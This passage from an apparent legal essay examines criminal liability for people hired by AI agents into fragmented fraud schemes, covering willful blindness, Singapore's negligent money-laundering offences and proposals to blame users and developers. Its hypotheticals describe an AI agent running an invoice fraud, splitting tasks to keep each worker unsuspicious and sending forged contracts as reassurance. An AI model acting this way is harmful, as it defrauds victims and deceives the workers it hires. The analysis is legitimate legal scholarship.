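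That decision helps contributors, but less than it first appears to. Macias was appealing a conviction for one crime, and he defended himself by saying he had been handling the proceeds of a different one. Posner was puzzled that prosecutors hadn't charged him with money laundering, which he called a "slam dunk". Ben's story about a trading firm is better than Macias's because nothing in it is criminal.

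Hiring through an AI agent may also leave better evidence of avoidance than hiring in a bar. Nobody recorded what Ray said to Jewell, but when a worker on a marketplace types "don't tell me what it's for" to an agent, the message is probably logged.

Other decisions have counted a failure to ask questions against the defendant. In an unpublished ruling, the Ninth Circuit (2016) considered the case of a man who had accepted a ride after strangers offered him $200 to unload cargo from a boat. He rode in a van for hours to a deserted beach, arriving at midnight, and a witness said that people in the van were talking about how to unload marijuana. The court held that a jury could treat his failure to inquire "under these circumstances" as deliberate ignorance. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2012) reported a similar ruling about a woman who said that she had simply followed orders in a fraudulent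 business. According to the ruling, she knew enough that her failure to inquire further was itself evidence of avoidance.

The case for treating silence as avoidance is strongest when the defendant's job included asking questions. Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Tantchev* (2019) summarises the case of a shipper who exported stolen cars in containers his customers had packed. He said he had never looked inside. The Seventh Circuit upheld the ostrich instruction, partly because he had years of experience in shipping and had cut off his normal curiosity. The same court went further this August, in a decision reproduced as Law.co's *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (2026). Musselman owned a medical practice that billed Medicare, the federal health insurer, for stick-on pain devices under a code for surgical implants. Medicare paid about $6,500 for a device that cost the practice $500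 or less, and six employees told her that something seemed wrong. The court held that failing to ask "natural and obvious questions" can be avoidance, particularly for a business owner with a heightened obligation to ask them. But it also said that the line between avoidance and indifference is thin, and the trial judge had thought the instruction a close call.

The courts in these appeals decided only whether the jury should have heard the instruction, not whether the defendant was guilty. Even so, the rulings follow a fairly consistent pattern, in which silence tends to count against a defendant if the circumstances are glaring or if people in his position normally check. Ben's circumstances are quite glaring, but he isn't a banker and doesn't hold any other position of that kind. *Macias* is the most natural precedent for him in the Seventh Circuit, but he has more reason to worry in the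 Ninth.

### Whether the reason for not asking matters

People avoid information for many reasons, some of them good. In *United States v. Heredia* (2007), a woman driving a car with drugs in it said she had become suspicious only on the highway, where it wasn't safe to stop and look. The Ninth Circuit held that a prosecutor need not prove that the defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defence later. Under the court's model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, jurors therefore decide only whether the defendant was aware of a high probability that the fact in question was true and deliberately avoided learning the truth. The judge may add, but doesn't have to, that avoiding the truth for safety reasons isn't deliberate avoidance.

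According to Simons, the First and Eleventh Circuits do appear to require that motive, and he would like a requirement of this kind everywhere. He worries that without one, the doctrine covers a person who doesn't investigate because investigating would be physically dangerous, or a lawyer whose professional duties discourage her from investigating her own client.

Paid contributors usually have a more ordinary motive for not looking. Suppose Ben thinks the money is probably criminal but doesn't reply to the bank because the agent has told him to hurry and he is afraid of losing his fee. In the Ninth Circuit his reason doesn't matter. Under the stricter rule he might escape liability because he was thinking about $9,000 and not about a future trial, although a jury might well conclude that he was thinking about both. A rule that lets him off because he was greedy rather than cunning seems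 hard to defend. Simons suggests a broader rule that would avoid this result by requiring that the defendant had some highly culpable reason for not looking.

Canadian law defines willful blindness partly by a person's reason for not inquiring. In *Sansregret v The Queen* (1985), a man broke into his former partner's house and threatened her, and she submitted to intercourse out of fear while pretending to want him back. He had done much the same a few weeks earlier, and there was evidence that he knew she had reported it as rape. The trial judge acquitted him because he honestly believed that she consented. He was convicted on appeal, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the conviction, holding that a person is willfully blind if he becomes aware of the need for some inquiry and declines to make it because he does not wish to know the truth.

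This rule is broader than *Global-Tech* in two ways. The defendant needs only to see a reason to inquire, even if he doesn't believe the fact is highly probable, and declining to inquire is enough without any further step. The man's honest belief was also no defense, whereas an actual belief in innocence is a complete defense under the Model Penal Code. If Ben thinks "I should really check this" and then decides he would rather not know, he is therefore more exposed to liability in Canada than in the United States, though the Canadian rule still requires that he had that thought.

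### The justification and the attack on it

The usual justification for treating willful blindness as knowledge is Browning's, that a willfully blind person is as culpable as one who knows. That claim needs more argument than he gave it. Simons quotes a principle from Alexander Sarch, a philosopher of criminal law, that if two people commit the same act and are otherwise identical, the one who is more confident of the incriminating fact is more culpable. On this principle, Jewell is less culpable than a driver who has seen the marijuana, unless something else makes up the difference.

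Sarch argues that a person who suspects he may be about to commit a crime has a duty to inform himself before he acts, and that breaching this duty can make him as blameworthy as someone who knew. On this view, only some willful ignorance is as bad as knowledge. Simons discusses Sarch's example of a drug company that declines to study a possible danger to a few patients because the delay would deprive many others of an urgent treatment. Perhaps the company should have done the study, but its reason was nearly good enough, so it is less blameworthy than a company that sells the drug knowing it will seriously harm those few.

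Another rationale depends on what the defendant would have done if he had known. If Ben would have forwarded the money anyway, his ignorance made no difference to his willingness to help a criminal. This rationale is appealing, but it requires a jury to decide what Ben would have done in a situation he never faced, and prosecutors will always be inclined to say he would have forwarded the money.

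Anthony Kennedy attacked the doctrine in 1976 and again 35 years later. In 1976 he was a judge on the Ninth Circuit, and he and three colleagues dissented from Browning's opinion. He wrote that the jury instruction did not require Jewell to have been aware of a high probability that there were drugs in the car, did not tell the jury to acquit him if he actually believed there were none, and allowed a conviction even if he was truly ignorant. Kennedy argued that a statute requiring knowledge cannot permit the conviction of someone who is truly ignorant, however unreasonable the ignorance. He gave the example of a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package on holiday in Mexico. The child may fully intend to carry it home without finding out what is inside, but he is completely innocent. Kennedy did not think Jewell was innocent, and agreed that a properly instructed jury could have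 convicted him.

Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter in *Global-Tech* (2011), argued that willful blindness is not knowledge, and that if a legislature has written "knowing", judges shouldn't extend the word to people they consider just as bad. He doubted that the willfully blind always are. He also thought the doctrine mostly unnecessary, because the law doesn't require certainty for knowledge, and a person's efforts to avoid the truth are often good evidence that he already knew it.

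Kennedy's argument about the meaning of "knowing" is hard to answer, but Browning is more convincing on whether the doctrine is needed. As Browning pointed out, some couriers don't know what they are carrying, and if the statute requires actual knowledge, a jury could convict them only by wrongly disbelieving them or ignoring the law. Kennedy was prepared to leave those people unpunished until the legislature decided otherwise.

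Simons accepts the doctrine in principle but objects to how courts use it. After reading hundreds of recent cases, he reports that judges rarely define "high probability", often fail to tell juries that recklessness isn't enough, and almost never explain what recklessness is. In one case, the instruction allowed the jury to find knowledge if the defendant was aware of a high probability and acted with "deliberate disregard" of it, which is very close to the Code's definition of recklessness. Appeals courts frequently find such mistakes but almost never reverse the conviction. Janis and Macias were exceptions, perhaps partly because of their judge. Simons concludes that courts should narrow the doctrine considerably or, better, stop using it until research shows that juries can apply it accurately.

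This criticism applies to people like Ben. A jury that has just heard how a manufacturer lost $180,000 will see all his red flags at once, already knowing about the fraud. Jurors could easily slide from "he must have suspected" to "he should have known". The more people prosecutors can reach through willful blindness, the more likely it is that some of them were only careless.

### What Ben and Eli would have to have thought

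The prosecutor's case is strongest if Ben has read the agent's messages, concluded that the money is very probably stolen, and then swiped away a fraud notice in his banking app because he already had a good idea of what it said. Both elements of willful blindness are then present. The same swipe was merely negligent when Ben had never thought of fraud, so it proves little unless the prosecutor can also show what he was thinking.

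The case would be even clearer if Ben rang his bank, said that the payment was for a boat he had sold, and took comfort when the bank let it through. Pentalpha did the same with its lawyer. A defendant in a Ninth Circuit case (2018) was similarly exposed because he admitted that "of course" he suspected he was transporting drugs, and he had let somebody modify his vehicle for smuggling without asking what it would carry.

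Eli delivered a sealed envelope without opening it. He chose not to learn what was inside, but so does every courier, and couriers aren't supposed to open other people's post. He is like the child with the package in Kennedy's example. His decision to leave the envelope shut matters legally only if he believed it very probably served a crime. To form that belief, he would need to have noticed something like the midnight beach or the conversation in the van.

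The shipper in *Tantchev* also did not open the containers, but he was an experienced exporter, and a jury could find that he had deliberately not given them the scrutiny he gave to other parts of his business, whereas Eli treated this envelope like all the others.

### How splitting the work lowers suspicion

Task fragmentation mainly makes the first element harder to prove, because courts consider what the individual defendant believed and don't add his suspicions to those of people he has never met.

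Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in 100 jobs of a certain kind belongs to a crime, and that any given red flag is five times as common in criminal jobs as in honest ones. A worker who sees one flag should raise the odds of crime from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of about 5%. A worker who sees three independent flags should multiply the odds by five three times, which gives 125:99, or about 56%. So one person who did three suspicious tasks might believe in a high probability of crime, while three people who did one each would all remain near 5%, and none of them would be willfully blind whatever they did next. Real people don't reason like this, but it is hard to dispute that dividing the tasks gives each worker less reason to suspect a crime.

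Some tasks look suspicious even to a worker who sees little else of the plan. A person can find it odd that $180,000 of a business's money would pass through a stranger's personal account without knowing about Ana's company or Dev's photographs. Ben's task alone contains several warning signs. Willful blindness is therefore most useful against people whose tasks would look suspicious on their own.

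The test is also subjective, which protects credulous people. An expert at Macias's trial testified that the sums he had handled were far too large for migrant smuggling. Posner answered that Macias may not have known that. A contributor who has never heard of money mules (people who receive and pass on criminal money) may see everything Ben saw and think only that he has been lucky.

### Asking and getting a plausible lie

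Suppose that Ben does tell the agent the arrangement seems strange, and within seconds it sends him a polite explanation, a supply contract and a letter from the trading firm's accountant, all false. If he believes them, he no longer thinks that crime is highly probable, so the first element fails. The second fails too, because he tried to learn the truth. An honest worker who asks a sensible question should not be liable under the doctrine, but an AI agent can produce this kind of reassurance for every worker with almost no effort.

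*Musselman* limits how far asking questions protects a defendant. Musselman had put her questions to the manufacturer of the pain devices and a consultant who worked for it, after warnings not to trust sellers of such devices about billing. The Seventh Circuit held that a defendant can't protect herself by taking steps that are "obviously not going to produce real answers" when better ones are available. It contrasted her with the defendant in *Ciesiolka*, an earlier case in which the ostrich instruction was wrong. He had genuinely tried several times to confirm the age of a person he was talking to online and had no other way of finding out.

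Ben falls somewhere between the two. The agent that hired him is an interested party, and his bank is an obvious alternative source that the agent has told him not to use. But he doesn't own a medical practice, he hasn't been warned by six colleagues, and the court in Law.co's text of *Musselman* accepted that people need not pursue every possible inquiry. If he asked the agent only so that he could say he had asked, he is probably still willfully blind. If the documents convinced him, he isn't, even if a more careful man would have called the bank.

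Chloe, who kept other people's laptops running at home, is closer to the defendant in *Ciesiolka*. If she asks who owns the machines and receives a plausible staff list, it isn't clear whom else she could have asked. Ana could do more, since a director can demand to see what her company sells. Accepting a director's title may even bring her closer to the people with heightened obligations, although her business, unlike Musselman's, was a shell. Either woman could be willfully blind if she had a strong suspicion, but on the facts in the example, a mild one is at least as likely.

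### Knowledge is not always the missing piece

A finding of willful blindness establishes only knowledge. That may be enough to convict Ben of a money offence he commits himself, but it isn't automatically enough for aiding someone else's crime, where American law generally also requires a purpose to see the crime succeed. Posner gives the example of a stationer who sells an address book to a woman he knows to be a prostitute. He isn't her accomplice, because the sale has very little to do with her success and she could easily buy an address book elsewhere. A courier or photographer who suspected something would have a similar argument.

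Posner thought that someone who deliberately avoids learning about a crime could still be an accomplice to it. If Janis had gone out of his way every morning to avoid seeing the house, that would have shown he wanted the gambling business to succeed, because he was trying to avoid knowledge that might force him to withdraw. The reasoning is ingenious, but it works better for a landlord with a continuing interest than for someone who does one errand and never hears from the agent again.

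The version of the invoice fraud with an innocent owner raises a different obstacle. Simons explains that in criminal law a person can know only what is true. If a court finds that there was no fraud because nobody intended one, there was no fraud for Ben to be willfully blind to. A prosecutor might still charge him with an attempt based on what he believed, and Simons sees no objection in principle to using willful blindness there. But the doctrine was designed for people who help the guilty, and it can't create a crime if the rest of the plan doesn't contain one.

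Within these limits, existing law covers a contributor who thinks a job is very probably criminal and takes steps to avoid finding out. In some courts, it also covers one who merely fails to ask when any sensible person would. Ben may well fit this description, and Ana and Chloe could. Dev and Eli do not, and neither does Ben if he believed the agent's documents or never wondered about the money. If he never wondered, he could be convicted only if a legislature chose to punish that failure.

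## The view that carelessness should be enough

In May 2023, Singapore's parliament chose to punish carelessness by creating offences of rash and negligent money laundering. It also created an offence for people who let criminal money pass through their accounts without making reasonable checks. A money mule there can now go to prison even if he never suspected anything.

Teo (2023), the minister who introduced the reform, relied heavily on police figures in *Second Reading of the CDSA and CMA Bills*. Between 2020 and 2022 the police investigated more than 19,000 money mules, but prosecutors took fewer than 250 to court, or about 1.3%. In one phishing scam involving the bank OCBC, 790 people lost S$13.7 million. The police identified more than 120 suspected mules but could charge only nine. Most of the mules they interviewed said they hadn't known that the money came from crime. Teo asked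 why such people would be deterred "if they can evade prosecution by simply claiming ignorance".

The figures are striking, but they prove less than she suggested. The old law also let prosecutors succeed by showing that the mule had reasonable grounds to believe the money was criminal, instead of actual knowledge, so a strict knowledge requirement can't explain the low number. In the same debate, Lim (2023), an opposition MP who supported the reform in principle, asked in *On the Computer Misuse Act* whether all the other cases had failed because intent couldn't be proved, or whether some had ended for different reasons. Teo's closing speech gave no breakdown. Some of the 19,000 were presumably innocent, and the police only warn some mules.

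A better argument for the reform is that carelessness is easier to prove than knowledge. Only the mule knows what he was thinking, and he has a strong reason to lie about it. Teo said that scammers had even taught some people how to lie to the police. It is much easier to establish whether a mule asked whose money it was, because any such question would probably be in writing. The difficulty of proving knowledge matters more when an AI agent does the hiring, because if it sends every worker a plausible cover story, each of them can use that story as a defence.

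### What Singapore's offences require

Singapore's *Corruption, Drug Trafficking and Other Serious Crimes (Confiscation of Benefits) (Amendment) Act* (2023) kept the original laundering offences and added less serious ones. For each offence, the money must actually be the proceeds of crime.

| Offence | What makes the person guilty | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Original offence | He knew, or had reasonable grounds to believe, that the money was criminal | S$500,000 and 10 years |
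| Rash laundering | He suspected it and carried on without checking | S$250,000 and 5 years |
| Negligent laundering | He missed red flags that a reasonable person would have noticed | S$150,000 and 3 years |
| Section 55A | He dealt with the money in one of four listed circumstances and can't prove the defence | S$50,000 and 3 years |

The descriptions of rashness and negligence come from Teo, who gives an example of each. Her rash mule is an online "accounts manager" who earns $2,000 a month for receiving money and sending on more than $100,000 a week. He suspects the money comes from crime but doesn't look into it. Her negligent mule rents his bank account to a stranger for $800 and says he suspected nothing, although an ordinary person would have found the offer too good to be true.

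Rashness is close to what the Model Penal Code calls recklessness. Negligence matches the Code's version less closely, because the Code requires a gross deviation from reasonable behaviour and Teo's description does not. If the courts follow her, a fairly ordinary lapse could be enough for a conviction.

Section 55A needs more explanation. According to the bill's explanatory statement, which Lim quoted, it applies "regardless of a person's mental state". The four circumstances are:

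- The sum is out of proportion to the person's known income.
- He lets somebody else use his payment account without taking reasonable steps to find out why.
- He receives or transfers money through his account without taking reasonable steps to find out its source or destination.
- He receives money from someone, or sends it to someone, without taking reasonable steps to find out who and where that person is.

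He then has a defence if he proves that he did not know, and had no reasonable ground to believe, that the money was criminal. This is nearly the same question as under the original offence, but the defendant now has the burden of proof. Because this defence exists, Section 55A is not strict liability in the full sense, although a careful mule who deleted his messages may struggle to prove it. The maximum prison term is the same as for negligent laundering, so a person who merely fails to prove his defence risks as long in prison as one whom a prosecutor has proved careless.

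Ben, who forwarded the manufacturer's $180,000, would have to persuade a court that he had no reasonable ground to believe the money came from crime. This would be very difficult, because the sum is presumably far more than he earns and he knew only what the agent told him about its source. The 5% fee and the advice not to discuss the transfer with his bank would also count against him.

The requirement to find out someone's identity and location is hard to apply to AI-directed plans. An AI agent is not a person and has no physical location in the usual sense, so Ben would have to look for whoever was behind it. The obvious way is to ask the agent, which can invent a name and an address. Teo's advice on red flags has a similar problem. The first common tactic on her list is that scammers don't present themselves in person, and AI agents never do. If agents become ordinary employers, every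 honest job they post will raise that red flag too, so it will be almost useless as a warning.

### Convictions since the reform

In July 2026, a Singapore court sent a 70-year-old woman, Christina Cheong, to prison for ten weeks. According to CNA's *Woman, 70, jailed for acting as money mule*, a man who called himself Liam had contacted her on Instagram. He said he was an engineer on an oil rig, and she came to regard him as her partner. He told her he couldn't reach a local bank account from the rig and needed money from his company for repairs. Over six days in December 2024 she received S$38,100 for him, at least S$2,000 of which came from the victim of a love scam. She passed on nearly all of the money and gained nothing.

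Her charge and its maximum penalty match section 55A. According to The Straits Times' *Repeat offender jailed for assisting love scammer* (2026), the prosecutor said she had reasonable grounds to believe the money was criminal and had failed to take reasonable steps to find out where it came from. The report also says she believed Liam's claims. On those facts, she would have a strong defence to willful blindness under *Global-Tech*.

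Cheong had been the victim of a love scam before, however. In 2017 she let another love scammer use her account and kept S$50,000 of the proceeds, and a court ordered psychiatric treatment as a result. In June 2023, after more scam money passed through her account, the police gave her a conditional warning and told her not to receive money for strangers again. A reasonable person with this history would have asked more questions about the oil rig. Her conviction is easier to defend than that of somebody who had never heard of love scams, and it doesn't settle how a court would treat that person.

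Prosecutors still use the more serious offences against people who suspected something. CNA's *Money mule gets jail and caning under updated law targeting scam syndicates* describes Yap Ching Gun, a 23-year-old Malaysian who travelled to Singapore to collect cash from supposed investors. He asked his recruiter for the company's name, but the recruiter said he didn't know it. Yap then received business cards with his photograph and a false name. He had "some suspicions", which sounds like rashness as Teo described it, but he pleaded guilty to a charge that he had grounds to believe he was helping with criminal proceeds. He had collected about S$8,200 from a 73-year-old, and the court sentenced him to seven months in prison and one stroke of the cane.

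The Parliament of Singapore's *Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act 2025* (2025) introduced caning, up to 12 strokes, as a possible punishment for mules who handle the proceeds of scams. It applies to the original laundering offences but not to the rash, negligent or section 55A versions. A mule convicted of handling another person's scam money can still avoid caning by proving that he took reasonable steps to keep such money out.

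The government's stated aim was to have far fewer mules, not more prosecutions, so a few convictions cannot show whether it is succeeding. When caning took effect at the end of December 2025, the Ministry of Home Affairs still considered the number of scams and the losses from them "concerning" (*Commencement of the Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act 2025*, 2025). Scams depend on much besides mules, so this is weak evidence that the carelessness offences failed and no evidence that they worked.

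### Similar offences elsewhere

Germany, like Singapore, punishes careless laundering. Under section 261 of the German Criminal Code, a person who handles criminal property commits an offence if he is grossly careless (*Leichtfertigkeit*) in failing to realise what it is. The maximum is two years in prison, compared with five for ordinary intentional laundering. The German standard is harder to meet than negligence as Teo describes it, because a mere lapse is not enough. Ben would probably still meet it, but Ana and Chloe might not.

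Division 400 of the Australian Criminal Code sets penalties for laundering according to the sum and the defendant's state of mind. For sums from A$100,000 up to A$1 million, the maximum is 20 years in prison for somebody who believes the money is criminal, 10 for recklessness and 4 for negligence. A separate offence in section 400.9, much like section 55A, covers property that it is reasonable to suspect comes from crime, unless the defendant proves that he had no reasonable grounds for suspicion. British laundering law, by contrast, generally requires at least suspicion.

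Britain has gone further for national security. Under section 3 of the National Security Act 2023, a person commits an offence if his conduct may materially assist a foreign intelligence service's activities relating to the UK and he knows this, or "ought reasonably to know" it, having regard to other matters known to him. Tying the test to what he already knew gives contributors some protection. If Dev photographed a reception area for a foreign spy and knew only that a design company wanted pictures, he would have had little to help him work out the truth. A photographer who also knew that his client was interested in the guards' shifts would be much more exposed to conviction. The maximum sentence is 14 years, so an offence based on carelessness can carry a heavy penalty.

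The American offence of unlicensed money transmission, in section 1960 of title 18 of the US Code, does not depend on where the money came from. It covers anybody who knowingly runs all or part of a money-transmitting business without a required state licence, whether or not he knew that he needed one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Ben's single transfer is probably not a business, but forwarding money for a fee every week might be.

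Licensing offences have an unusual advantage in the version of the invoice fraud where the owner is innocent. If a court finds that nobody committed fraud, the money isn't the proceeds of crime, so lowering the mental state required for laundering doesn't help a prosecutor. An unlicensed business is unlawful even if none of the money it moves comes from crime. However, a conviction for lacking a licence doesn't establish whether Ben was at fault for the manufacturer's loss.

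### Krook's proposals for hired workers

Krook suggests two ways of extending liability to people hired by AI agents. One is a duty of care, which he thinks courts may develop over time. Workers would have to take reasonable care to ensure that an agent was not giving them illegal orders, making errors or otherwise acting unlawfully. His example, much like Ben's, is a worker who accepts a huge transfer of money without checking it. The duty would become more demanding as the dangers of AI agents became better known, especially after major incidents.

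He also proposes holding users and workers strictly liable for "common knowledge risks". He does not define the phrase or explain how the rule would apply to workers. His fuller discussions of strict liability concern users and developers. He compares users to keepers of dangerous animals, and developers to chemical manufacturers whose products get into waterways.

If a worker is liable only for risks that everybody knows about, the proposal is close to negligence. Ben would be liable, since most people would presumably recognise the danger of passing a stranger's money through their own account, but Dev would not, since few would see any danger in photographing a lobby. The practical difference is that a court would not ask whether the particular worker had behaved reasonably. But if the common knowledge is only that AI agents sometimes commit crimes, every job from an agent carries a known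 risk and all five workers are liable. Krook needs to choose between these readings.

The two analogies also don't fit the workers well. The owner of a dangerous dog decides to keep it and can build a fence, and a chemical company can inspect its tanks. Eli does not control the agent and can't see what else it is doing. Strict liability makes less sense for somebody who does one small job in a dangerous activity than for the people who choose to run it and can make it safer.

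The proposed duty of care also covers too much. Ben can reasonably check a transfer with his bank, but he cannot find out whether an agent is "otherwise acting unlawfully" in jobs it has given to four strangers. A workable duty would have to be limited to the worker's own task. Civil courts could enforce it by awarding damages, without a breach having to be a crime.

### The five workers under five standards

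Suppose a legislature makes it an offence to do a paid task that helps a fraud. The agent's owner is guilty, so there is a fraud to help, and each task contributed to it. The offence could require any of five mental states about the fact that the task serves a crime, with these results for the invoice fraud:

| | Actual knowledge | Willful blindness | Recklessness | Negligence | Strict liability |
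|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, the director | No, if she believed in the investor | Only if she thought a crime very probable and avoided finding out | Only if the absent owner made her suspect a crime and she signed anyway | Perhaps: she can't say what her own company sells, but some nominee directors do lawful work | Yes: she registered the company |
| Ben, the mule | No, if he believed in the trading firm | Only if he thought the money very probably criminal and, say, ignored his bank's calls | Only if he suspected the money was criminal and forwarded it anyway | Yes: the fee, the hurry and the secrecy would have stopped a reasonable person | Yes: he forwarded the money |
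| Chloe, the laptop host | No, if she believed in the remote staff | Only if she thought a crime very probable and avoided finding out | Only if the unseen operator worried her and she kept the machines running | Perhaps: she never met the owners, but remote work is common | Yes: she ran the laptops |
| Dev, the photographer | No: he thought designers wanted the pictures | No: nothing made a crime seem likely | No: he saw no risk to disregard | No: a careful photographer would have taken the job | Yes: he took the pictures |
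| Eli, the courier | No: he thought he was carrying contracts | No: a sealed envelope is normal | No: he saw no risk to disregard | No: a careful courier would have delivered it | Yes: he delivered the envelope |

A negligence standard would therefore certainly make Ben liable, and perhaps Ana and Chloe too. In their rows, the results under willful blindness and recklessness all depend on what the person was thinking, which is why prosecutors find such cases hard. A court can decide whether Ben was negligent from the job offer and the messages, without deciding whether he is lying about what he was thinking.

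Section 55A would fall between the last two columns, but it covers only property that comes from crime. Ben is the only one of the five it clearly covers. Ana might be "concerned in" the arrangement if her company's account received the money. Eli is not covered because his envelope held papers. If the envelope had held stolen cash and he had taken no steps to identify the recipient, he might have had to prove his innocence, though he would have had a good chance of doing so.

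CNA's *Malaysian courier in Singapore collected 1,600 gold bars from scam victim* describes a man who resembles Eli in some ways but had more reason to be suspicious. Turah Raju Subramaniam earned S$50 a job and obeyed an instruction not to open an envelope. But he asked what was in it, learned that it was cash, noticed how thick it was and felt "funny". He later admitted that he had known the cash must be illegal. After that delivery, he collected gold bars worth more than S$412,000 from a scam victim. His sentence of 38 months on a single charge exceeded the maximum for negligent laundering or section 55A, so he must have been guilty of something more serious than failing to check. Eli never had a conversation like the one about the envelope, and he had no reason to start one.

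### Punishment without blame

If Ben never thought of fraud, he did not choose to help a criminal or even to take a risk, and some people think only such choices should be punished. Defenders of negligence offences can reply that he had enough information to suspect fraud and could easily have done so. We blame a driver who changes lanes without looking, though he never decides to endanger anyone. The reply seems right in Ben's case, because his carelessness was considerable and he could have checked by phoning his bank.

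The reply assumes that the person could have done better. Lim told parliament about a constituent whose account the police had frozen after suspicious transfers. The woman couldn't explain coherently what had happened, and seemed to Lim easily confused and cognitively impaired. A reasonable person would have noticed the warning signs, but perhaps this woman could not. Teo answered that the police would consider a suspect's mental capacity, and that prosecutors would ask whether prosecuting was in the public interest even if they had enough evidence. She also said the offences were not aimed at people who had been genuinely tricked.

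These statements about how officials intend to behave are reassuring, but they leave a vulnerable person dependent on those officials' discretion when they may have nobody else to prosecute. Writing the protection into the offence would be safer, for instance by asking what a reasonable person with the defendant's abilities would have noticed.

Courts don't always accept arguments based on a defendant's mental condition. CNA's *'Highly gullible' woman acted as money mule; court rejects mental condition arguments* (2026) concerns a woman with below-average intelligence who, according to a psychiatric report, struggled to understand money laundering and believed that the scammers were her friends. The court rejected the arguments based on her condition.

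There is no such reply for Dev and Eli, because neither missed anything. Supporters of strict liability have to argue from its effects, which are also doubtful. A threat of punishment can make Ben check a transfer more carefully, but Eli could not learn that his envelope was part of a fraud however carefully he examined it.

### Who would bear the cost

Carelessness offences are likely to affect people who are short of money most. Yap was looking for part-time work. The Straits Times' *Jail for man linked to foreigner who fled before others were nabbed* reports the case of Chen Yiren, who came to Singapore from China on a construction company's work permit but never worked for the company. He took a job running errands for a rich foreigner and received nearly S$11.6 million in cash on his employer's behalf. He suspected something illegal but didn't ask, because he "saw himself as merely a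 worker". The court sentenced him to almost 22 months in prison on four charges. His employer had left the country in August 2023. Yap's recruiter was a Telegram contact called Hades, and Cheong knew Liam only as a name on a screen.

Chen and Yap had suspicions, so neither is an example of punishment for mere carelessness. But their cases show who takes these jobs and why a worker might not question an employer. A rule that requires workers to ask is easy to follow for somebody who can do without the job, but much harder for a migrant who needs the income, may know little about local banking and may fear that calling the police will affect his permit.

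The defenders' best answer is that the victims are often vulnerable too. CNA's *Money mule who handled about S$450,000* describes a Singaporean who owed money to loan sharks and agreed to receive and withdraw cash for two men who said they worked for one of the loan sharks. His account took in S$73,804 of an 88-year-old woman's money, and it held S$8.61 when the police checked. Teo pointed out that each mule may have several such victims. Their losses don't depend on what the mule was thinking.

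Defenders also point to the lower penalties. Cheong's ten-week sentence was far below the three-year maximum. But the maximum fine for negligent laundering is more than 180 times what Teo's negligent mule earned from renting out his account, and a poor worker can lose his job and home after even a short sentence. Legislatures could reduce the burden by reserving prison for people who at least suspected something. They could also protect mules who come forward. One Singaporean MP suggested that a careless person who quickly reported a transaction to the police should not be liable, but Teo promised only that the authorities would take a prompt report into account. With a firm promise, the police would probably recover more money, because a worker who had just realised his mistake would have a reason to call them while the funds were still in his account.

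### The effect on ordinary gig work

Strict liability would force every courier to risk a criminal record. Suppose that one parcel in 1,000 serves some crime, that nothing distinguishes these parcels from the rest, and that Eli makes 200 deliveries a year. His chance of carrying at least one is about 18% in a year and 63% over five years, and being careful wouldn't reduce it. He could demand higher pay for the risk or find other work, and honest customers would bear most of the cost.

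A defence for workers who make reasonable checks removes most of this problem, provided they know what counts as a check. Eli could verify the recipient's address and keep the agent's messages, but many small jobs would no longer be worth doing if the law required him to investigate the sender's business. Krook's broad duty of care has the same fault, because sensible people who face a vague duty and a possible criminal charge will refuse all work from AI agents, including the great majority that is presumably honest.

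Singapore's offences do less damage to ordinary work because they concern property that comes from crime, and section 55A deals mainly with payment accounts. Very few honest jobs involve passing a stranger's money through a personal account, so little is lost if workers become afraid to take them. Teo advised people to keep their accounts for their own use. Ben could have followed that advice without knowing anything about the plan, but the only comparable rule that would have kept Dev out of the fraud is never to photograph an office for a stranger.

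## The view that blame belongs to users, developers and platforms

Dev could have avoided taking part in the invoice fraud only by turning down ordinary work, and some people would acquit him for that reason. They would then ask who could have prevented the plan with reasonable effort. The obvious candidates are the user who started the agent, the developer who built it and the platform where it hired people.

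### A fair chance to avoid the crime

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known defence of the principle behind this view in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). He thought it wrong to punish someone who lacked either the capacity or a fair opportunity to obey the law, partly because limiting criminal law in this way lets people determine by their own choices whether they will be punished. Strict liability would take that control away from a courier who unknowingly carried out part of a plan.

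The principle protects Dev and Eli, but not every contributor. Hart accepted that punishing negligence can be fair. He would ask whether the accused failed to take precautions that a reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken, and then whether this particular person could have taken them. Ben, for example, could have phoned his bank. So someone can think the law doesn't fail when it acquits Eli, and still want Ben convicted of something.

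Hart's principle also limits when the law can fairly punish anyone else. A user or an engineer who could not have prevented the fraud has the same claim to acquittal as Eli, so the case for blaming them depends on what they could foresee and control.

### Users

Blame is easy to assign to a user who intends the crime, because he is guilty of committing it through innocent agents. Krook would add an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI agent's guardrails, the built-in restrictions on what it will do. This could be useful when a user plans a fraud with software alone. He has no human partner to conspire with, but he might already have committed the bypassing offence, and his chat log would probably show it.

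The owner who typed "raise money" and went on holiday is a harder case. He may have been reckless in releasing the agent if he knew there was a substantial risk that it would commit a crime. But fraud generally requires an intention to defraud, so recklessness about what the agent might do doesn't make him guilty of it. The Model Penal Code makes it an offence to recklessly place another person in danger of death or serious injury, and this could apply to a user who released an agent that he knew might arrange something dangerous. The Code has no general equivalent for endangering other people's money, so a legislature that wanted to punish this owner would probably have to create such an offence.

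Krook's comparison with the keeper of a dangerous animal suggests how. In English civil law, the keeper of a tiger must pay for the harm it does even if he took every care, because the whole species is dangerous. The keeper of a dog is strictly liable, roughly speaking, only if he knew of the trait that made this dog dangerous. If AI agents are treated like tigers, anyone who uses one, even to book a holiday, is liable for any harm it does. If they are treated like dogs, the user is liable only if he had some warning, such as having seen his agent invent invoices the month before. The second reading is much easier to reconcile with Hart.

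The comparison is too hard on users in one respect, because a keeper can see his dog and hold the lead. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities of AI models, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that agents act so quickly and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Few users could meet a duty to watch everything, so a duty to set limits beforehand is more reasonable. The business owner could have taken a few minutes to require the agent to get his approval before it billed or hired anyone.

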